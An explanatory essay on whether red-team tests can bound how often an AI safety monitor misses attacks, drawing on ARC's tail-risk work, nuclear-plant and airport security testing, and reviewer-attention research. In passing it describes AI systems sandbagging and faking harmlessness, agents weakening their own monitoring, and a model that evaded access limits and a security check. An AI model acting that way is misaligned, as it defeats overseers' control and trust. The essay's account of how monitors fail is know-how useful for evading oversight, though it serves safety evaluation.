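For catastrophes, the tolerable rate may be so low that no search can test it directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has built a research programme on this problem. The argument in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concerns an AI system $M$ that receives an input $x$, such as a project description, and suggests an action $M(x)$. A detector $C$ outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to know

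$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big),$$

the probability of a catastrophic action when inputs come from a given source $\mathcal{D}$. The same expression covers a monitor's misses if $C$ flags actions that are catastrophic and that the monitor lets through.

A red team searches for an input that makes $C$ output 1. If such inputs are rare enough, the team will run out of computing power before it finds one. The search then can't distinguish a system that fails on one in a trillion inputs from one that never fails. ARC concludes that searching for failures can't produce systems that people can trust never to behave catastrophically.

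ARC's alternative is to treat the red team as a process that generates inputs, and to estimate how likely it is to produce one that triggers a catastrophic action. That probability can be above zero even if no test so far has triggered one. ARC expects it to be much higher for hostile systems than for harmless ones. A system that only pretends to be harmless has to recognise tests, and it will sometimes fail, if only very rarely. A harmless system would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The estimate could therefore be off by a large factor and still distinguish the two.

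But how can anyone estimate the probability of something that has never been seen? The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that an analysis of the detector shows that it fires only when three conditions hold together, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. Then

$$P = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

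Finding a single case by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The estimate is right only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC uses an example to show how easily an assumption of independence can go wrong. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models the network one layer at a time misses the connection between the answers, so it treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. ARC calls its own layer-by-layer framework "fundamentally flawed", partly for this reason, and presents it as a way to explain the idea.

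The estimate also depends on the source of inputs and on the detector. A hostile system may act only on one particular opportunity that the testers don't know about and can't reproduce. It can also look harmless by this measure if it can identify catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognising. ARC has ideas for both problems but doesn't claim to have solved either.

### Searching and correcting for the search

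When ARC published the argument in 2024, it reported that its methods had not beaten baselines that use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Importance sampling deliberately makes the event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change.

Suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger, and that a tester finds a way to generate inputs of which one in ten contains it. The tester's inputs contain the trigger 100 million times too often, so each hit counts for one hundred-millionth. If 1,000 such inputs give 100 hits, the estimate is

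$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-8}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-9},$$

which is the right answer from only 1,000 runs.

Wu and Hilton, working at ARC, compared such methods on three small language models. The event was a harmless one, in which the model picked a particular token (a word or piece of a word) to follow random text of some kind, such as Spanish words or hexadecimal digits. They chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs per estimate, too few for most of these events to occur even once in plain sampling.

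The two importance-sampling methods did best. A method similar to ARC's approach came next. It splits the model's internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve did barely better than guessing the same number every time.

This is a good result for red teams, because importance sampling is a red-team search with a correction added. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester can turn any search method into an estimator if they can work out how much more often the search produces each input than the original source would. When the search finds a failure, the tester can then estimate how common it is as well as show that it exists.

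But the estimator has the same weakness as the search. If the search finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No search could find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers and each is about equally likely.

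### What has changed since

The ranking of these methods has become less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. The method starts with many of the model's internal states and keeps those that come closest to producing the chosen token. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats the process until some produce the token. Multiplying the shares that survived each stage gives the estimate, much as multiplying thirty coin-flip probabilities of one half gives the chance of thirty heads in a row, about one in a billion.

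When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on two of the models and roughly tied for first on the third. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had passed every method's output through a curve fitted to the known true rates, which also replaced the zeros. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't fit such a curve, so Wu and Hilton's ranking may have made importance sampling look better than it should.

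The older method, which recombines internal states, scored better than the new one when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone who needs an upper bound might well prefer it. But it isn't guaranteed to overestimate, and the estimates in these experiments scatter widely around the true values. Parulekar and Liu describe their own estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. All the tests used models with at most four layers and single-token events, which is very far from an agent that hides an attack in a week of coding work.

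The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since beaten random sampling in a different setting. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple type of neural network from its weights, without running it. On networks with four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. For rare events, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities that were 100 times too small for sampling to measure with similar computation. However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. ARC says its methods rely on this, and that trained networks will be much harder to handle.

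In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also notes that nobody can predict from the internal workings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it solves simple maths problems. They have to run it and count. So for now, evaluators of large AI systems have no proven way to quantify failures that their searches can't find.

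### Does the red team have to be perfect?

Defenders of red-teaming can reasonably reply that the premise $D \le R$ doesn't require $R$ to equal $M$. A red team only has to do at least as well as the attackers the monitor will actually face, most of which will have less time and information. If today's AI systems would attack clumsily, a skilled team that has studied the monitor for a month would probably do better than they would, even if it misses the best attack.

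The reply is strongest when the team is clearly more skilled than the attacker, which is harder to show when the attacker is an advanced AI system. The obvious stand-in is the system itself, since it has the same abilities and habits, but evaluators are then asking a possibly hostile model to reveal its best attack on its own monitor. Redwood Research warns that a model that writes its own tests could deliberately include signs that they are tests. Developers might have to use other models instead, and those may be weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count sandbagging, in which an AI system hides what it can do, among the things that could undermine risk management itself.

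Suppose, using invented numbers, that human testers reach a miss rate of 6% and that the model would reach 20% if it tried its hardest. The testers' 6% would then be too low to serve as a ceiling.

| The model is | Model's score as red team | Best-found miss rate | Miss rate if the model attacks in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, and does its best | 20% | 20% | It doesn't attack |
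| Hostile, and holds back | 2% | 6% | 20% |

The ceiling holds for a harmless model but is too low for a hostile one. The human testers limit the error, since the reported figure can't fall below what they achieve without the model's help. To measure the full 20%, the evaluators would need a way to make a hostile model try its hardest.

One option is to train the model by rewarding every successful attack, which leaves it less room to hold back. This works only if the model sometimes tries its better attacks. Another option is to leave the suspect model out of the red team and give human testers and weaker models enough extra knowledge and time to make up for their lower skill. The premise is then that these advantages outweigh the skill gap, and evaluators have to test it again as models improve.

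### How much a clean result is worth

Evaluators can also ask how likely the red team was to find a serious hole if the monitor had one. Suppose they start out 20% sure that there is such a hole, and the team finds nothing. The clean result is more probable if there is no hole, and the ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call a Bayes factor, determines how far the evaluators should change their minds:

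| Chance that the team finds a serious hole if one exists | Bayes factor of a clean result | Remaining chance of a hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 1.2% |

Redwood Research applies the same arithmetic to whether a model is secretly hostile. It wants a factor of about 20 before a developer relies on such tests, but thinks they might provide a factor of 2 and doubts they can reach 10. Tests of a monitor may be somewhat more informative, because evaluators can tell when an attack has got through, whereas a strange action in Redwood's setting could be an honest mistake. In both settings, nobody knows how hard a team has to search before its failure to find a problem is meaningful evidence.

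Evaluators can partly measure how likely a red team is to find a weakness. They can plant known weaknesses in copies of the monitor, give the copies to the red team without saying what they changed, and count how many the team finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, they can be 95% confident that its detection rate for weaknesses of that kind is at least 78%. At 78%, finding nothing in the real monitor would lower a 20% chance of a weakness to about 5%. The test is less informative if a hostile model is on the team, since the model could report only the weaknesses it suspects were planted.

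## Which attack routes do red teams miss?

Planted weaknesses can be used to measure how well a red team finds the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant, but not what happens with an attack route that neither the evaluators nor the team considered. A red team can fall short because its attacks on a known route are too weak or because the test omits a route entirely. Both problems make the best-found miss rate too low, but they need different remedies.

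Let $R$ again be the best-found miss rate and $M$ the true worst case, and write $M_K$ for the worst case over the routes that the test covers. The shortfall splits into two parts:

$$M - R = (M_K - R) + (M - M_K).$$

In the earlier example, a red team reports 20% from three routes, and an overlooked fourth would reach 40%. If the best possible attack on the three known routes would reach 26%, weak attacks account for 6 points of the 20-point shortfall and the missing route for 14. With more time and skill, the team can get closer to 26%, but it can't exceed that until the test includes the fourth route.

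Two American security programmes have struggled with these problems for decades. The main dispute at nuclear power plants has been over what the test leaves out, while the main problem at airports has been that routine testers were too easy to catch.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, stages mock attacks on each plant every three years. Its inspectors study the site's defences and plan the attacks with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force with simulated weapons then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. The plant must be able to defeat an attacker who fits the "design basis threat", an official list of attackers' possible numbers, training, weapons and tactics. Only a general version of the list is public.

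Plants pass nearly all of these exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. It rates 30 as effective, two as ineffective and one as marginal, meaning the guards won but the attackers first "destroyed" some of their targets. Eight exercises were rated ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports one failure in 23 for 2014.

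Two failures in 33 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%, which limits what this record can prove. The list is a more serious limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and reported that the mock attackers could use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics on the list. A pass therefore meant that the guards could stop that particular attacker. The NRC did not claim that the list described the largest attack possible.

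GAO called the process for revising the list after the September 11, 2001, attacks generally logical, but it objected to how some items were removed. The NRC's threat analysts had drafted changes and asked the nuclear industry, among others, for comments. The industry wanted certain weapons removed, partly because it considered them too expensive to defend against, and the analysts removed them. NRC officials said further study of the intelligence had persuaded them to do so. GAO did not dispute this, but it concluded that the process made the list appear to be based on what the industry found feasible.

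The NRC's commissioners then left out two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. The commissioners judged that a private security force couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against these weapons. GAO accepted that commissioners may make such judgements, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for what was reasonable. It recommended that the NRC set written criteria and have a different office deal with the industry, so that the analysts could assess the threat undisturbed.

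Attack by air was also missing. The analysts had considered intruders who arrive by air but left them out because past attacks on fixed sites had rarely used that method. The commission also held that private guards can't be expected to stop an airborne attack. A 1967 rule excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". According to NRC officials, it was meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

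So a route can be absent from a test even when several people have thought of it. Leaving it out can be sensible when someone else is responsible for guarding it, as the military is for foreign attacks. But an attacker may use the route no matter who guards it, so a miss rate measured without it is not an upper bound on the total risk. An AI developer that writes its own list of routes also has a conflict of interest, because it would have to pay for the defences each new item requires.

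Still, the NRC had a list, and GAO could compare the analysts' draft with the final version. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations working with AI don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and calls the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature. If a developer has no such list, outsiders can hardly tell what its red team left out.

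The NRC also approved a test that went beyond the list. Plants that clearly defeated the first two mock attacks of an inspection could volunteer for another with a stronger attacker. Evaluators of a monitor could do the same by giving the red team tools that they don't expect a real attacker to have. If the miss rate rises sharply once the team goes beyond the list, a good score within it is little reassurance.

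### Covert tests at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at about 450 US airports. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had beaten its checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screeners who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The official results are still classified. If the reported count is right, 70 tests were enough to estimate the miss rate with a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 99%.

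Both news reports called the testers "red teams", which suggests specialists. But in *TSA*, Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his own auditors had done the testing at eight airports, "without any special knowledge or training". If they got through 96% of the time, trained attackers would presumably do at least as well, so the tests were enough to show that the checkpoints were bad. However, a high catch rate against untrained testers wouldn't show that a checkpoint could stop trained attackers.

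TSA had staff at each airport run covert tests in which role players tried to carry prohibited items through screening. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that TSA concluded the earlier pass rates were probably too high. The likely reason is that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding role players whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results shrank after headquarters began to press local managers about it.

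The contractor's testers lowered the scores using the same kinds of attack at the same checkpoints. The main difference seems to have been that the screeners didn't know the testers. The problem was a weak attack on a known route, and using independent testers largely fixed it.

Roth's account in Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* seems to point the other way. He says the 2015 result surprised nobody at TSA because the agency's internal tests had shown much the same. However, TSA had two covert testing programmes, and GAO's finding about inflated scores concerned only one of them. Probably one part of TSA had accurate results while the routine reports from airports were more favourable. GAO also found in 2019 that one programme's office consulted TSA's assessment of likely threats when choosing scenarios, while the other's relied largely on its staff's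 professional judgement.

Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress that all four rounds of the inspector general's covert tests since 2014 had found vulnerabilities. Later rounds found them too. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) describes one, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes the most recent.

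| Year of report | What the testers tried | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Checked baggage | Vulnerabilities, with no improvement since 2009 |
| 2015 | Passenger checkpoints at 8 airports | "Disappointing and troubling" |
| 2017 | Passenger checkpoints at 20 airports | Vulnerabilities in staff, equipment and procedures |
| 2019 | Doors and gates to secure areas at 9 airports | Vulnerabilities in staff and procedures |
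| 2022 | Checked baggage | Vulnerabilities in staff, equipment and procedures |
| 2025 | Passenger checkpoints | Serious concerns, details classified |

These results don't show whether screening has improved, because the detection rates are secret. They do show that finding a weakness doesn't mean it gets fixed. In June 2016, a year after the failed tests became public, 21 of TSA's 22 planned corrective actions were still open (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). The department let only 13 people see a key finding of the latest audit, none of them TSA leaders. Five months after the report, the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's response.

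The airport experience is also relevant to nuclear plants. After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC plans to stop running mock attacks and instead observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. Inspectors will still be watching, whereas local airport tests often had no such observers. But in 2006 GAO had already noticed a lapse that may have alerted a plant's guards to a planned attack, and such leaks are harder to prevent when the guards' colleagues write the scenario. An AI developer takes the same risk if the team responsible for a monitor also runs the red team.

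### Routes that people learned from events

Real events have often prompted officials to add new attack routes to their lists. The NRC added vehicle bombs after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a vehicle into a nuclear plant site, both in 1993. It increased the assumed number of attackers after September 11, 2001. Congress then asked for another revision, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) described proposals that included several teams attacking from different points at once.

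Aviation has a similar history. French police questioned Richard Reid and let him go before he boarded a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes. Only the passengers and crew stopped him. Later plots used liquids and printer cartridges. Some old routes also reopen. Since 2025, passengers at US checkpoints have been able to keep their shoes on, and investigators in the latest audit questioned whether the scanners can reliably detect threats in footwear.

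People may have imagined these attacks beforehand. The planners of September 11 had considered nuclear plants as targets. But the NRC chooses what goes on the list by looking at how often terrorists have used a weapon or tactic, where, and against what kind of target. An attack without a precedent will score badly on all three criteria, however easily an analyst can imagine it, so the list will tend to lag behind the attackers.

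AI developers have had such surprises in 2026, including from the agents that weakened their own monitoring and the long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use. On one task, users had told that model to post results only inside the company, but it got around limits on outside access and also published them on a public site. On another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and found a way past a security check that had blocked it.

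Both incidents involved a known risk, that an AI system might get around a restriction, but the tests had missed the model's persistence. Earlier models usually gave up at an obstacle and went back to the user, whereas this one kept trying, in one case for an hour. The difference between a weak attack and a missing route is therefore not always clear. A test that stops after a few minutes can cover the right restriction but still miss every way past it that takes an hour to find.

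OpenAI reports that models that did better on the new tests it built from such failures also behaved more safely in later use. It also concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, closely watched use. This approach works well for failures that people notice and can tolerate. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen it and used the results. That did no harm in this case, but if the first example of a new route is a catastrophe, a test built from it will come too late to prevent the damage.

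### Counting what nobody has found

Nobody can list the attack routes that red teams have missed, but some statistical methods estimate how many there are or how often they would turn up. The best-known method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It bases its estimate on the number of things that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts, and the evaluators sort them by route. Twelve of the routes occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attempt will use a new route is

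$$u \approx \frac{\text{routes seen exactly once}}{\text{attempts}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 200 attempts at random. The chance that none of the other 199 used its route is 12 in 200, because only twelve routes occur once. If all the attempts come independently from the same source, the next attempt has nearly the same chance of using a new route.

If $R$ were a true ceiling for the known routes, an evaluator could use $u$ to add an allowance for the unknown ones. In the worst case, every attempt by a new route gets through, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most

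$$(1-u)R + u.$$

With $R = 6\%$ and $u = 6\%$, this comes to about 12%, twice the red team's figure. But the 12% applies only to an attacker who chooses routes the way the red team does. An attacker who knows a route the team never found can use it every time, which makes $u$ 100%.

Software testers have used the same idea. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Marcel Böhme and colleagues treated each input as a captured animal and each part of the program it reaches as a species. The number of parts that exactly one input has reached, divided by the total number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will reach a new part.

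This estimate goes wrong when the search adapts to what it finds. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and generate variations on them, so a bug that was nearly impossible to reach in the first hour may be quite easy to reach by the tenth. The estimate comes out too low because it draws on the whole record, including the early hours when the bug was hard to find. In 2021 Böhme and colleagues showed that this error can lead an engineer to stop testing far too soon, and proposed estimators that correct for it.

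A red team's choice of attacks can bias the estimate in either direction. If the team in the example repeats each of its twelve one-off attacks to refine them, no route occurs exactly once. The estimate then falls from 6% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about the routes it hasn't found. If the team instead never uses a route twice, every route occurs once and the estimate is 100%. One remedy is to have testers make their first attempts separately, before they see one another's results, and to use only those attempts for the estimate. They can share what they know and refine their attacks afterwards.

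### What two teams can reveal

Another method compares two teams that work separately. Suppose the first finds 20 routes, the second finds 15, and 10 routes appear on both lists. Together they know of $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ routes. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the routes there are, then its 15 routes are half the total:

$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

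About five routes would then remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. If there were really 40 routes, two independent teams that found 20 and 15 would still have 10 or more in common about one time in ten. At least 15 routes would then remain unfound, instead of five.

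Similar thinking is a bigger problem. Suppose there are 60 routes, of which 20 are easy to think of and 40 are hard. Each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy route and a 10% chance of finding any hard one, and the teams never talk to each other. On average, they would get these results:

| | Easy routes | Hard routes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes that exist | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by each team | 16 | 4 | 20 |
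| Found by both teams | 12.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

The formula gives $20 \times 20 / 13.2$, or about 30 routes in total. The teams know of about 27 between them, so they would conclude that three or four are missing, when the true total is 33 and about six are missing. The estimate is too low because the routes that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, so their lists overlap more than the formula assumes, even though neither team copied from the other.

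Two human teams that have read the same papers would probably have this problem, and so would two AI red teams built on the same model. Evaluators can reduce it by choosing people with different training and giving them different tools. They shouldn't divide the routes between the teams, because that would make the estimate too high. If the two teams in the first example had only 3 routes in common, the formula would give a total of 100. When the teams work on the same problem and think alike, evaluators should treat the estimated remainder as a rough minimum.

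Even a correct count of the unknown routes wouldn't show how dangerous they are. Five unknown routes might all have a miss rate near zero, or one of them might get through every time. The count is most useful as a warning. If two teams with similar skills find almost entirely different routes, there are probably many more to find, and neither team's best attack should be trusted much as an upper bound on the miss rate.

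### Do estimates from past data avoid the problem?

Estimates of the catch rate miss new attack routes too. Planted tests measure the catch rate only for attacks that someone thought of planting. Records of real incidents include only the attacks that someone noticed, and a successful attack may look like ordinary work. TSA had years of routine test results, and its figures were still too high. An evaluator who rejects the red team's ceiling because it misses routes can't solve that problem by switching to past frequencies.

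But a missing route undermines a ceiling more than an estimate, because a ceiling is supposed to hold for every possible attack. Suppose a monitor missed about 2% of the attacks it faced this year, and a much better route exists that nobody has used. The 2% is still accurate for this year, but a ceiling of 6% is already wrong. The estimate loses this advantage once someone uses it to argue that next year will be safe, as a safety case must. Both figures then depend on the assumption that no attacker will find the better route.

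An estimate is also easier to correct than a worst-case bound, because each new kind of attack adds to the record, but the correction again comes too late to prevent a first catastrophe.

By this reply's reasoning, the two methods are roughly equal on unknown routes in a safety case. But a dated record has one advantage, which is that it shows how often new routes have turned up. If developers found a new one in three of the last four quarters, they shouldn't plan for a year without any. A single red-team exercise can't show that rate, however good the team is.

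## How long does a red-team result stay valid?

A red team tests a monitor over a few days or weeks, and people then rely on the result for months. The condition $D \le R$, that the red team does at least as well as any attacker in deployment, therefore needs dates. If the team tests at time 0, its result is a ceiling at a later time $t$ only if

$$D_t \le R_0.$$

A worst-case test is meant to give a result that doesn't depend on $t$, and it does so for attackers who learn more about the tested monitor, as long as the test covered everything they could learn. But the result depends on $t$ again when the monitor enters a condition that the test left out, or when an attacker is more capable than the red team was.

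Evaluators can simulate some later conditions, for example by testing reviewers at the end of a night shift. A long quiet period is much harder to simulate, because the red team is there to attack.

### Reviewers who almost never see an attack

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took much less time to decide that a display contained none.

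Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, in addition to giving up the search sooner.

A simple model shows how much effect a stricter standard can have by itself. Suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score and blocks everything above a threshold. Harmless actions average 0 and attacks average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

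| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 roughly reproduces the rise from 7% to 30%, although the reviewer can tell attacks from harmless actions just as well as before. A higher threshold even makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If a fraction $q$ of actions are attacks, the threshold with the fewest errors is

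$$1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The formula gives a best threshold of 1.5 when half of the actions are attacks and 3.03 when 1% are. At 3.03, the reviewer misses half of the attacks. The formula weights a miss and a false alarm equally. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% would be 1.5 again. A missed catastrophe is far worse than that, but a reviewer who has approved harmless commands for a month may not set the threshold accordingly.

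Later research has largely confirmed the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it.

The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a luggage-screening game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap may come from players' lack of practice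 with the rarest items.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects what a developer should do. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to people answering too quickly, and finds that they often catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. If so, a developer could hold each approved command for a few seconds so that reviewers can take back their approval. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50%, blames wandering attention instead. Holding the command won't help a reviewer who isn't paying attention.

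All these experiments used pictures, so their percentages don't carry over directly to reviewers of an AI agent's commands. The closest evidence is Anthropic's study, whose testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though every session contained one. A reviewer in a quiet deployment would probably see far fewer dangerous commands.

### Why a busy exercise flatters the reviewers

Red teams have good reason to attack often, because every attack provides data and reviewers' time is expensive. But frequent attacks also keep reviewers alert. If reviewers behaved like the volunteers in the 2005 study, a red team would measure a miss rate of 7% when half of the actions were attacks. The same reviewers would miss 30% of the same attacks if attacks made up only 1% of the actions. So even a red team that found the best possible attack could report an upper bound on the miss rate that was less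 than a quarter of the true rate.

Matching how often attacks occur in deployment takes a lot of work. If one action in 100 is an attack, reviewers would have to check 30,000 actions to complete the 300 clean trials that a 1% limit requires. At one in 10,000, they would have to check three million. Evaluators can spread the checking over many months by hiding a few attacks in ordinary work, but other conditions may have changed by then.

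Those hidden attacks also affect the reviewers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, for instance by having people search in pairs or forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. In the study of probe trials, scattering known targets through the task and telling people afterwards whether they had answered correctly worked better. But the improvement for a target depended on how often it appeared among the probes.

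Planted tests can make reviewers more alert, but perhaps mainly to the kinds of attack that evaluators plant. If the tests all imitate data theft, reviewers may get better at spotting data theft without improving at spotting sabotage. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often they catch sabotage, and their catch rate for data theft might fall if the developer stopped planting tests.

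Paying reviewers for catches may help too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

### Attention over a shift

Reviewers can also get worse during a shift. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

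*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly vanish, whereas a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A command awaiting approval also stays on the screen, so in this respect reviewing AI actions is easier than the task in a vigilance experiment. Anthropic's testers had this advantage, yet their catch rate still fell sharply during a session. Habit may explain some of that fall, since someone who has approved dozens of prompts without trouble may stop reading them.

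Rarity and tiredness can occur together, so evaluators would have to hide some attacks near the end of long, uneventful shifts.

### What changes for an automated monitor

A classifier's test results can go out of date even though it doesn't get bored as a human reviewer might. Its inputs change, and its developers update it and replace the AI system it monitors.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of attacks during short tasks and 15% during long ones. If short tasks make up 90% of the work and attacks are equally common in both, the overall miss rate is 3.3%. If long tasks grow to half of the work, the rate rises to 8.5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The worst-case figure of 15% stays valid throughout. A ceiling has this advantage over an average until users start giving the agent a kind of task that the test left out.

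Updates to the monitor cause another problem. Developers retrain a classifier, rewrite its instructions or relax its threshold after complaints about false alarms. Even an update that improves the average can raise the ceiling, as these invented miss rates show:

| Attack route | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 9% |
| Average | 5% | 4.3% |
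| Worst | 6% | 9% |

If the developer re-tests only route 1, which used to be the worst, it will find a drop from 6% to 2% and overlook the new weakness in route 3.

The monitor may also depend on details of the model it watches. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes such a system at OpenAI, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, the whole sequence of events and any available reasoning.

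The amount of readable reasoning can vary between models because developers train each one differently. A catch rate measured on a model that explains every step poorly predicts the rate for one that writes a few terse notes. Classifiers that read internal activity are even more specific to one model version. Training changes what the internal numbers represent, so the developer may have to refit and retest the classifier for each new model.

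The coverage of monitoring also changes. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That cost gives a company a reason to reduce coverage later, and any reduction would be another reason to re-test.

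### Attackers that improve after the test

Recent tests of hacking ability show how quickly a red team can fall behind. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

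AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Evaluators who had used Sol as their red team would have reported a success rate of zero, which would not have applied to either Astra model.

Such a sudden change is less surprising for a task with many steps. If an attack has 20 steps, and the attacker completes each one with probability $s$ independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability $s^{20}$:

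| Chance of completing each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

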